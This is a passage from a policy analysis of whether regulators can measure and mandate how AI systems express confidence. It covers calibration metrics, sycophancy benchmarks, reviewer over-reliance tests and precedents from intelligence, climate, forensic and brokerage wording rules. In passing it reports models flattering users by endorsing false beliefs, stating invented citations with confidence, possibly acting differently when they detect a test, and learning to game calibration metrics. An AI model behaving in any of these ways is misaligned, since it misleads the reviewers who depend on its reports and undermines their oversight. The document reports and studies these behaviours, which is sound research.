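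The Florida complaint describes lawyers who filed briefs citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Courts fined one in California $10,000, one in New York $5,000 and one in Florida $1,000. A lawyer who signs a brief is in practice its reviewer, and has the training to recognise a false citation and easy access to the databases that would expose it. The courts held the lawyers responsible, which is fair because checking a citation takes a few minutes. Florida now argues that OpenAI shares the blame because it marketed ChatGPT as reliable and did not disclose in its advertisements that ChatGPT can make things up.

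This part of the case could matter more to reviewers than the allegations about flattery. Florida's statute counts businesses as consumers, so a law firm or a clinic could benefit from a ruling that a company deceived its customers about how far they can trust its product. But the claim is mainly about advertising, so OpenAI could correct its advertisements and still leave invented citations looking as authoritative as real ones.

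## Can communication style be measured well enough to regulate?

A regulator needs a pass-or-fail test to enforce a rule on how an AI presents its answers. Good tests exist for confidence stated in numbers, as long as someone can check whether each answer was right. Hedging words are harder to score because readers disagree about what they mean, and the results of flattery tests depend heavily on the tester's method. The most relevant measure for oversight is how often reviewers accept wrong answers, but measuring this is expensive.

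### Scoring confidence in numbers

To test calibration, an evaluator needs two facts about each answer: the system's stated confidence, and whether the answer was right. The usual measure, *expected calibration error* (ECE), sorts answers into bins by stated confidence. It then compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

> ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

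The *Brier score* treats each answer separately:

> Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect score is zero on both measures. Squaring gives more weight to confident errors, so a wrong answer at 95% confidence adds 0.9025 to the total before averaging, while one at 50% adds 0.25.

Suppose two prescribing systems each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. System A states 95% confidence every time. Its ECE is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25, and its Brier score is 0.70 × 0.05² + 0.30 × 0.95² = 0.2725. System B states 90% confidence on 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 50% on the other 50, of which 25 are right. Its confidence matches its accuracy in both bins, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.05 × 0.9² + 0.50 × 0.5² = 0.17.

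A pharmacist with time to check only 50 answers would check the ones that System B marked 50% and find 25 of its 30 errors. With System A, the pharmacist would have to pick at random and would find about 15.

A perfect ECE does not guarantee this benefit. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a system can reach an ECE of zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. System C in the table below does this. A third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), detects it. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

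| System | Right answers | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 of 100 | 95% on all | 0.25 | 0.2725 | 0.50 |
| B | 70 of 100 | 90% on half, 50% on half | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| C | 70 of 100 | 70% on all | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| D | 98 of 100 | 100% on all | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

System D has an excellent Brier score because the measure also rewards accuracy. Yet it presents its two errors with complete certainty, and nothing on the screen helps a reviewer find them. A legal limit on ECE or the Brier score alone would therefore not ensure that reviewers get the help they most need, which is in finding errors.

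### How well calibrated are current models?

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models, mostly from 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended on difficulty. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34.2% confidence on average, but their real chance of being right was 9.6%. On easy science and reading questions, most were underconfident. A provider could therefore pass a calibration test by choosing easy questions, so a regulator would have to control the question set.

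ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Brier scores ranged from 0.103, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% each time. These differences are large enough for a threshold to separate good products from bad ones. The worst model was also one of Google's newest, so a regulator could not assume that calibration improves with each release.

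Calibration can be far worse at the limits of a model's ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved mathematical conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. On the 87 that were valid and still open, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). The forecasts were still useful for ranking the conjectures, since the model resolved four of the 17 it had rated at 75% or more and five of the other 70. The model made its forecasts before attempting the problems, which is probably harder than judging a finished answer.

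Buyers can seldom look up a model's calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the reports gave calibration results, although most of the benchmarks in them already provide what is needed to calculate them.

### Turning words into numbers

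Many systems express doubt in words, so an evaluator first has to decide what probability each word stands for. One method is a lookup table, such as the one in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), which combines several studies of human readers. In a 1967 study, readers put "likely" at 72% on average. In a 1982 study, the middle half of readers put it between 55% and 85%.

An average hides how differently people interpret the same word. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also infer a higher probability from the same word when the outcome is more serious, so "possible bleeding" may sound more likely than "possible mild rash".

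In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked ten native speakers of each of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that a sentence might express. In English, the average range was 23 percentage points. Ratings also differed by language. Japanese speakers rated very confident phrases lower, and Italian and Hindi speakers rated the least confident ones higher. A hedge that works in an English test might therefore be too weak for an Italian hospital.

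Another method is to have a second language model estimate the probability that a reader would infer from an answer's wording. This is inexpensive, and the judge model in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) consistently gave higher probabilities to phrases that expressed more confidence. But *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites evidence that a model's interpretation of a phrase depends partly on how likely the model already rates the statement to be. A judge model that shares the tested system's mistake about a statement might therefore miss a hedge that a human reader would notice.

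Human raters can agree on what counts as a hedge if they have clear definitions. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues had two raters sort answers into hedged, qualified and assertive. Their agreement was only moderate at first (0.498 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but after rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again, they agreed completely. However, agreement does not prove the raters are measuring the right thing. Both had also marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the researchers had to change 247 labels.

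In the corrected results, hedging was a weak sign that an answer was wrong. Across five open-weight models, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, and hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56. The researchers also removed a key detail from each question, for example by asking about "this chief" without naming him. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and they hedged their wrong guesses about as often as their wrong answers to clear questions.

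### Does the wording match the model's own uncertainty?

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes a standard called *faithful uncertainty*, under which a model's wording should match its internal uncertainty, whether or not the answer is right. This standard does not require a model to warn readers about errors it cannot detect, which a provider could object is impossible.

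*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes how to measure whether a model's wording matches its confidence. The evaluator asks the same question many times and counts how often the new answers are consistent with the original one. Suppose the original answer says nitrofurantoin is "clearly" the better drug, and 60 of 100 new answers agree that it is better. The model's internal confidence is then 0.6, but readers might take "clearly" to mean 0.95, a gap of 0.35. A smaller average gap means the wording is more faithful.

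This test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a bank could use it on a prediction about a supermarket contract years before anyone knew the outcome. But a model that makes the same mistake every time would pass while sounding completely sure, so the test is better at detecting false confidence than at showing that an answer deserves trust.

Terranova and colleagues compared several kinds of confidence on multiple-choice questions. The models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by consistency across repeated answers, then confidence expressed in words. Stated percentages, the easiest kind to regulate, were the worst calibrated, which is a reason to test them and not merely require them.

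### What training does to calibration

Developers first train language models to predict text, then to follow instructions and give answers that people like. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage, but the second stage worsens their calibration. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction training worsened the calibration of internal probabilities but improved that of stated confidence, which is what reviewers see.

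Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the scoring of popular tests encourages language models to hallucinate. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a test instead deducts L points for an error, a guess with a chance p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) points on average, which is more than zero only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). Without a penalty, a model scores better on average by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right, but with a three-point penalty it does so only when that chance is above 75%.

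Their experiment shows how this can discourage developers from fixing overconfidence. The researchers had models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer trying to top an accuracy ranking would reject the change. With a one-point penalty for errors, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

The researchers suggest stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust its caution to the stakes. When they did this with penalties of three and nine points, all four frontier models scored below zero without the abstention method, which is worse than if they had never answered.

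This explanation is plausible, and training experiments support it. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), small models became most overconfident when the reward depended only on correctness. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that adding a Brier score to the reward substantially improved calibration without reducing accuracy. Providers could therefore probably improve poor calibration if a rule required it, although these results may not carry over fully to the largest models.

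### How researchers test for sycophancy

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three kinds of test. The first checks whether the model abandons a correct answer when the evaluator disputes it. The second measures how often the model agrees with a user's stated opinion on politics or philosophy. The third measures how far the model goes to protect the user's self-image in social and moral dilemmas.

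The first is the most suitable for regulation because it has a right answer, but the definition of failure still matters. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophancy in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases, while models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7%. The same models could pass or fail a legal limit of 20%, depending on which figure regulators used.

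The length of the conversation matters too. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a stubborn user who believes something false, such as that traffic lights use weight sensors in the road. The simulated user raises a new objection each turn, for up to 25 turns, and a judge model records whether the tested model gives in. The table shows the share of 100 false beliefs that each model had endorsed:

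| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

These figures include the 2 to 8% of cases in which the model did not give the correct position even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was both one of the models tested and the judge, which may have biased its own result, though a human rater agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. A doctor who disputes a drug warning will probably object once or twice, so the five-turn figures are more relevant to most oversight than the 25-turn ones.

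Tests without a right answer are harder to interpret. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) counts the considerations for and against a user's position in the responses of 102 models. Every model gave more support than opposition on average. This could be flattery, or it could be good advice if most users had sensible plans. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.60 and Opus 5 at 1.77, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. These scores can be used to compare the two versions, but nobody knows what score would be low enough to protect a reviewer.

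### Measuring the reviewer

A regulator could measure the effect of style on reviewers directly. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the usual design to research on human advice, in which a "judge" receives a recommendation from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. A comparison of two wordings in the Spanish agency's "forced error" mode, with reviewers assigned at random, would fit this design and produce two rates:

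- Over-reliance: wrong outputs accepted ÷ wrong outputs shown
- Under-reliance: right outputs rejected ÷ right outputs shown

Regulators would need to measure both over-reliance and under-reliance, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect over-reliance score. Suppose that more tentative wording cuts the acceptance of wrong drug recommendations from 40% to 30% but raises the rejection of right ones from 10% to 15%. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, doctors accept 10 fewer wrong recommendations and reject 45 more right ones. A limit on over-reliance alone would not count those additional rejections. The change may still be worthwhile if the errors could kill someone and a needless rejection only leads to a phone call.

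The test needs roughly 350 independent decisions about wrong outputs from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level. This figure comes from 7.85 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ 0.1², where 7.85 reflects the chosen 80% power and 5% significance level. Detecting the rise from 10% to 15% takes about 680 decisions about right outputs from each group.

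Decisions by the same doctor are correlated, because a doctor who trusts one output tends to trust others. If each doctor judges ten wrong outputs and the correlation between one doctor's decisions is 0.1, the number of decisions needed in each group rises by a factor of 1.9, to about 670 from 67 doctors. The trial of traffic-light ratings found an effect with only 72 doctors, perhaps because it graded their reasoning instead of counting acceptances.

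Evaluators could use real cases instead of planting errors, but if the system is wrong only 5% of the time, they would need 7,000 cases per group to get 350 errors. Planting errors is cheaper, although frequent errors may make reviewers more suspicious than they are at work. The cost to providers could therefore depend on whether the draft European standard's clause on testing for automation bias requires an experiment like this.

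The two rates can also be used only if a reviewer accepts or rejects the whole output. A loan officer can approve the bakery's loan but delete the sentence about the supermarket contract. An evaluator would then have to score each claim in the memo separately and decide which ones mattered.

### Why a system that passes may still mislead

Deployers can change a system's style after the test. Naveed and Fain, for example, used only written instructions to make GPT-5.4-mini far less accurate under pressure. A model that passes as a neutral assistant may fail once a hospital tells it to be reassuring. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) partly addresses this by testing 13 models both as a generic assistant and under 275 invented personas. For a product already in use, testing with the deployer's actual instructions would be simpler.

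Updates create a similar problem, because a result for one version may not hold for the next. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), average sycophancy rose from 1.43 in Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 in Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in Gemini 3.0, although the differences were small overall. Automated tests are cheap enough to repeat after every update, but experiments on reviewers usually are not.

A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Few real users raise 24 short, one-sentence objections in a row, so a model could learn to keep its answer in that situation and still change it when an ordinary customer objects. Evaluators can make this less likely by replaying real conversations with personal data removed.

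Developers may also train a model to meet the metric without making it more useful to reviewers. Yona and colleagues warn that a model might learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare, rather than when it is uncertain. *ConfidenceBench* keeps its questions private, which helps, but a provider that takes the same test repeatedly can still learn which kinds of answers score well.

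### Which measures could support a legal threshold?

| Measure | Could it support a threshold today? | Main condition or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration of stated percentages | Yes, where someone can check the answers | The test must use realistic cases and also measure AUROC |
| Keeping a right answer when a user objects | Yes, for settled facts | The rule must fix the number and type of objections |
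| Reviewers' over-reliance and under-reliance | Yes, as a comparison between two presentations | It needs hundreds of decisions |
| Hedging words | No, but providers could publish results | Readers interpret the same phrase differently |
| Match between wording and internal uncertainty | No, but it can expose false confidence | A model can repeat the same error consistently |
| Praise and warmth | No | Nobody has established what level causes reviewers to make errors |

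Calibration is the most practical starting point. A rule could require, for example, that at least 85% of the answers a system labels "90% sure" are right. An inspector could estimate that share to within about five percentage points from 140 such answers. An experiment on reviewers would need far more data. Banks already run similar checks when they back-test their models that predict loan defaults.

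Regulators could limit how often a system gives in to false objections, but the limit would be hard to set. All four commercial models in Tang and colleagues' test endorsed at least a quarter of the false beliefs within five turns, so a strict limit would exclude all four. A regulator could begin with a short list of facts that matter in a particular use, such as dangerous drug combinations, and require a prescribing system to stand by nearly all of them when a user wrongly objects.

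## What happened when rules fixed how human experts state confidence?

Some professions had rules for how experts word their certainty long before language models existed. US intelligence analysts must choose from a fixed list of probability terms, and the UN's climate reports use a similar list. Fingerprint examiners at the US Justice Department are not allowed to claim they are infallible, and US stockbrokers are not allowed to exaggerate. The best evidence on how readers understand such wording concerns the climate reports. Most people misread the terms even when they could look up the definitions. Printing numbers beside the words helped, but most readers still got them wrong.

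### Two lists of probability terms

An October 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction turned out to be badly wrong. According to the National Intelligence University, it was one of several estimates that stated levels of confidence without explaining them. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to pass a 2004 law requiring evaluations of whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty. Marchio recounts in *If the Weatherman Can* that a head of the Defense Intelligence Agency had already wondered in the 1970s why analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did.

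The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, issued Directive 203 in 2007. The 2015 revision, *Analytic Standards*, divides probabilities into seven ranges and allows two terms for each. An analyst can call a 70% chance "likely" or "probable", but a report that mixes the two sets of terms must explain that the paired terms mean the same thing.

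The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. No single wrong forecast prompted its list. The panel wanted its three working groups to express uncertainty in the same way, and an outside review in 2010 had recommended changes. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out these definitions, shown here beside the intelligence agencies' main set:

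| Term | Directive 203 | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Not used | 99–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Not used |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance, or about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Not used |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Not used | 0–1% |

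Under their respective rules, an intelligence analyst would call a 60% chance "likely", while an author for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change would call it "about as likely as not". The panel's ranges also overlap, so a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

Both lists separate likelihood, the chance that something will happen, from confidence, which is how good the grounds are for that judgement. An analyst can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but might also put the chance of a coup at 50% with low confidence because the only source is a rumour. Directive 203 forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, since readers could easily confuse "high confidence" with "very likely". The panel's five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high", depend on the evidence and how far it agrees, and authors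 are not supposed to treat them as probabilities.

Under the directive, the tentative warfarin message might read:

> Nitrofurantoin is probably the better choice. Confidence in this judgement is low, because no recent kidney test is on file.

The doctor now learns both that the software favours the drug and that a test could change its advice. The original "probably" did not separate these two points.

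Directive 203 covers more than probability words. Analysts must distinguish information from their own assumptions and judgements. The bakery memo's prediction about the supermarket contract would fail this standard. Analysts should also say what new evidence would change their minds, and should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. This last rule is a useful safeguard against hedging everything.

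The climate guidance deals with a problem that the FDA left unresolved in its lung-transplant example. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that people interpret a 10% chance of dying more negatively than a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest that authors consider reporting both.

Enforcement is much stronger for the analysts than for the climate panel. Each agency must review its own reports against the standards, and every year it must report to ODNI and train its analysts. ODNI also reviews reports from across the agencies and presents its findings to Congress, while an independent ombuds handles analysts' complaints. The climate panel relies on its Review Editors to keep the language consistent, and the guidance sets no penalties. Its authors have applied the scales inconsistently, and interviews with them suggest that they interpret the framework in two fundamentally different ways.

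### How readers understood the climate panel's terms

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers interpret these terms as the panel intends. They asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers used a slider to give their best estimate of the intended probability, and its lowest and highest possible values.

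One group saw only the sentences. A second group also saw the panel's definitions and could reopen them at any time by clicking a button. The table shows how many people in each group gave a range that fell entirely within the panel's own:

| Term | No definitions | Definitions available |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely (over 90%) | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely (over 66%) | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| Unlikely (under 33%) | 9.2% | 23.9% |
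| Very unlikely (under 10%) | 4.6% | 7.5% |

This test is strict, because someone who thought "very likely" meant 88 to 99% would fail it. But participants' best estimates were often outside the panel's ranges too. About half of each group gave a range for "very unlikely" that was entirely above 10%, so having the definitions made almost no difference for that term. The wording of the sentences may have caused some of these errors, since three of the six with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a double negative, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue" to become more frequent.

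The problem extends beyond one American university. A later paper, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), summarises almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. A government planner might therefore read a warning meant as more than 90% likely as about 75% likely, and prepare too little.

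The researchers also tested printing the range next to the word every time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, the share of people who interpreted the terms as the panel meant them rose from 27% to 40%. Readers also distinguished the terms from each other better and interpreted them more similarly across languages. This last result matters for AI products because Terranova and colleagues found that speakers of different languages interpret expressions of confidence differently.

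Yet 60% of readers gave answers that didn't fit a range printed in the same sentence. One of the researchers thought people let their opinions about climate change affect their reading. A doctor who already favours a drug might discount a number in the same way.

Budescu also recommends redefining the terms to match how people ordinarily use them. The researchers worked out new ranges from American participants' everyday use of the words, then tested them against the answers from Australia and the UK. About 40% of interpretations fitted the new ranges, compared with 26% for the panel's. Part of this gain probably comes from widening the ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely". Wider ranges are easier to match, but they give the reader less information.

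These experiments bear on whether to regulate documentation or what appears on the screen. The panel's table of definitions works like a manual, and having it a click away helped only slightly. A provider that tried to satisfy Article 14(4)(c) of the AI Act by defining "likely" in its instructions could expect a similarly small benefit for busy reviewers.

### What fingerprint examiners may not claim

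Fingerprint examiners long claimed their method was infallible. *More than Zero* (Cole, 2005) describes the case of Stephan Cowans, who spent six and a half years in prison for shooting a Boston police officer. The only evidence against him was a fingerprint and eyewitness testimony. DNA tests then showed he was not the gunman, and the police admitted that the fingerprint evidence was wrong. Several experts had been involved in the error, including some working for the defence.

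The Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Latent Print Discipline* (2020) allows its examiners three conclusions when they compare prints: "source identification", "source exclusion" and "inconclusive". It also bans several ways of overstating them. Examiners may not:

- claim that the method is infallible or has a zero error rate
- claim absolute or 100% certainty
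- claim that a print came from one source "to the exclusion of all other sources"
- use the word "individualize", or base a conclusion on a print's "uniqueness"
- refer to a "reasonable degree of scientific certainty", unless a judge or the law requires it
- cite the number of examinations they have done as a direct measure of a conclusion's accuracy
- give a numerical probability without relevant and appropriate data

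Just as experts were banned from citing past examinations, a chatbot could be banned from citing the millions of cases in its training data. Citing them could make it sound authoritative but would not help a doctor judge whether its advice about a particular patient was right.

The approved wording is still very strong. "Source identification" means that, in the examiner's opinion, the chance that the two prints came from different sources is "negligible". Forensic Resources' *Uniform language for testimony and reporting for fingerprints* supports the bans but argues that the language still goes beyond what the data support. The criticism is fair, because jurors may hear little difference between "certain" and "a negligible chance of error". The examiners in the Cowans case could also have followed all of these rules and still reported a source identification, because the rules limit what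 an examiner can claim about a conclusion but don't prevent the conclusion from being wrong.

Stating confidence as a number can still mislead people. In 2017, the US Army's fingerprint examiners changed their wording to report how many times more probable the observed match is if the two prints have the same source than if they have different sources. Suppose that figure is 1,000, and that before the comparison the suspect was one of 10,000 people who were equally likely to have left the print. The match raises the odds that the suspect left it from 1:9,999 to 1,000:9,999, a probability of only about 9%. A juror who heard "1,000 times more probable" could easily think the suspect almost certainly left the print. An AI system that reported the strength of evidence for a diagnosis in this form could mislead a doctor in the same way.

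The Justice Department treats its language as a quality assurance measure and attaches the document to laboratory reports or keeps it in the case file. The document gives defendants no enforceable rights. It also does not cover state and local laboratories, although most US prosecutions take place in state courts.

### What brokers may not promise

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, requires brokers' communications to be "fair and balanced" and to give a sound basis for evaluating the facts, but its rule has no list of approved terms. The rule, *2210. Communications with the Public*, bans any "false, exaggerated, unwarranted, promissory or misleading" claim. Brokers may put information in a footnote only if that doesn't make the communication harder to understand.

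The rule has also long banned most predictions of how an investment will perform. Mondaq's *Saw This Coming* explains the concern that projections can be misleading or persuasive, particularly to ordinary investors. In October 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved an exception. Almazora (2026) reports in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* that a broker can now give a projection if it suits the intended audience's likely finances and goals, explains its assumptions and risks, and has a recorded source. The exception generally doesn't cover messages to the general public, so whether a forecast is acceptable depends on who reads it.

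FINRA first proposed that projections also have a "reasonable basis", but dropped that requirement after objections. FINRA (2026) argued that its general standards provide equivalent protection. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, countered that investors and regulators would be unable to test whether projections were fair. The dispute shows that a broad standard is hard to check, because somebody has to judge whether a phrase like "strong growth ahead" is exaggerated, whereas anyone can check whether an analyst used "likely" for a 70% chance.

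At a brokerage, that person is usually a *registered principal*, a qualified supervisor who must approve most material for retail investors before the firm uses it. Firms must also file some of it with FINRA, which can conduct spot checks. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) reports that 176 of 1,315 filings in one category between 2023 and 2025 broke its rules. FINRA considers this 13% rate relatively low, but a principal must approve every communication before the firm files it, so a human reviewer had already passed those 176. The figure also covers only compliance with the rules and doesn't show whether investors understood the wording.

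The rule applies to AI-written text, and firms are fully responsible for that text. However, in the same notice, FINRA proposed letting firms decide which kinds of retail material need advance approval, partly because of the speed and volume of AI-generated messages. The standards for wording would stay the same, but fewer people would check each message before it reaches a customer.

Even the current rule does little to help reviewers, because it covers what a firm sends to investors but not its internal communications. An AI assistant could tell a broker that a fund "is sure to recover" without breaking the rule, which would apply only when the broker repeated the claim to a customer.

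### What would be different for AI

All four rules depend on an organisation with some authority over the writers. For example, ODNI can train analysts, and the Justice Department can supervise its examiners. Each rule is also meant for a particular audience, such as officials, jurors or investors. Three of the four limit experts to a short list of terms or conclusions.

A general-purpose language model has no such fixed audience. It might answer an intelligence analyst, a climate researcher and a nurse, who could each interpret "likely" differently. Directive 203 uses one list of probability terms for many subjects, from elections to missiles, but its readers work with that list regularly. Most chatbot users will never read the provider's definitions, so the provider would do better to print the probability range beside the word.

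A list of terms also cannot make a model's confidence correct, because a model could choose the right term for its stated confidence and still overstate its accuracy. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the models' average confidence was 88%, which is "very likely" under Directive 203, but their accuracy was 79%, which is only "likely".

A provider would also have to decide which probability the word describes. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) finds that the climate panel calculates its likelihoods with two kinds of statistics that define probability differently. A similar problem arises with language models, because a model's internal probabilities, its consistency across repeated answers and the percentage given in its answer can all differ.

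AI has one large practical advantage because a provider can change a system's wording for every user at once. ODNI has to retrain its analysts each year, and the climate panel has to persuade hundreds of scientists to use its terms consistently. A provider could also repeat the experiment by Budescu and colleagues with thousands of users, randomly showing them different wordings and measuring which ones they understood. If a wording misled people, the provider could replace it within days.

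Because of the same speed, bad wording would reach millions of readers before anyone noticed. Providers might also use such tests to find the wording that users like best, which may not be the wording that users understand best.

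## Should communication style be a regulated property?

A law could regulate the way an AI system presents its answers as a property of the product, like its accuracy or cybersecurity. There is a good case for regulating stated confidence in high-stakes uses, but a weak one for regulating warmth, because there is little evidence that warmth affects reviewers. Most objections concern how to write such a rule, but US free-speech law could block some versions.

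Take an invented hospital that uses a language model to help sort patients in its emergency department. A nurse enters each patient's symptoms and vital signs, and the assistant suggests whether the patient needs urgent care or can wait. A 58-year-old woman arrives with nausea, tiredness and a burning feeling in her chest. The assistant writes:

> Clearly acid reflux. Can wait.

An AI triage assistant might tell a nurse that a patient's chest pain is "clearly" reflux. It probably is, but a heart attack can feel similar, and the nurse has nine other people waiting. The EU's AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, so Article 14, which covers human oversight, will apply to the assistant. In the US, the FDA would probably treat the assistant as a device because the decision is urgent. Neither the EU nor the US rules settle whether the assistant may write "clearly" when the diagnosis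 is only probable.

### The case for regulating presentation

The argument for regulating communication style is that providers control how a system presents its answers, and the presentation affects how much people rely on them. A law that depends on human reviewers may therefore fail if it does not address what influences them.

The first premise is largely true. The second is well supported for stated confidence and lay readers, but much less so for trained reviewers. The conclusion is only that a mandate may fail. Training, a second reviewer or a shorter queue might make up for a misleading message, although there is little evidence for these remedies.

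A better argument for regulation is that a provider whose model admits doubt may lose customers to one whose model doesn't. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, cite research in which the people who rate answers during training prefer ones that sound assertive or match their own beliefs. A hospital might prefer the franker product but would struggle to identify it, because providers seldom publish calibration results. Overconfidence could therefore persist even if every provider knew it was harmful. A rule that applied to every provider would remove the competitive disadvantage of admitting doubt.

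Better reviewers may not be enough either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) argues that flattery can mislead even an idealised reasoner who updates correctly on the evidence. If so, no amount of training would fully protect a user. But delusional spiraling takes a long conversation, so the argument may not apply to a triage nurse who reads one short message per patient.

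### A duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues make the most ambitious proposal, a legal duty on providers to minimise *careless speech*, by which they mean plausible, confident answers that contain subtle errors, oversimplifications or bias. They consider it more dangerous than obvious hallucination because it can convince experts as well as the public.

They argue that existing EU law does not address this harm. The disclosure rule in Article 50 of the AI Act does not help people judge whether a machine's answers are true. The revised Product Liability Directive provides compensation mainly for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, whereas careless speech usually does its damage gradually, by degrading what a society knows.

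The proposed duty would require providers to align their models with reliable evidence and draw on diverse, representative sources, instead of favouring the most common claims in the training data. They would also have to report publicly on how they do this and involve the public on contentious topics. No single body would decide what is true. The University of Oxford's summary, *Large language models pose risk to society and need tighter regulation* (2024), adds that providers would build fact checking and confidence scoring into outputs.

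The most promising precedent they find is a German case about Google's autocomplete. When people typed the name of a food-supplement company's chairman, Google suggested adding "fraud" and "Scientology", neither of which had any basis in fact. The chairman lost in two lower courts, but the Federal Court of Justice ruled for him in 2013. Google's suggestions reflected what other people had searched for, but the court accepted that users expect them to have some real connection to the name.

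The ruling is narrower than the proposed duty. It concerned a person's reputation, and Google had to act only after someone reported a problem. Under a similar rule, the triage assistant's provider would have to prevent a repeat only after a hospital reported that the assistant kept mistaking heart attacks for reflux, so the first few patients would get no protection.

The proposal identifies a real harm, but most of it would do little for a reviewer. A model could draw on excellent, varied sources and still write "clearly" when it should write "probably". Confidence scores would help the nurse most, but they are only one of several measures. The proposal would also be difficult to enforce. Wachter and colleagues explain that liability law fails because the harms of careless speech are hard to measure, and a regulator trying to prove a breach of the duty they propose would often face the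 same problem.

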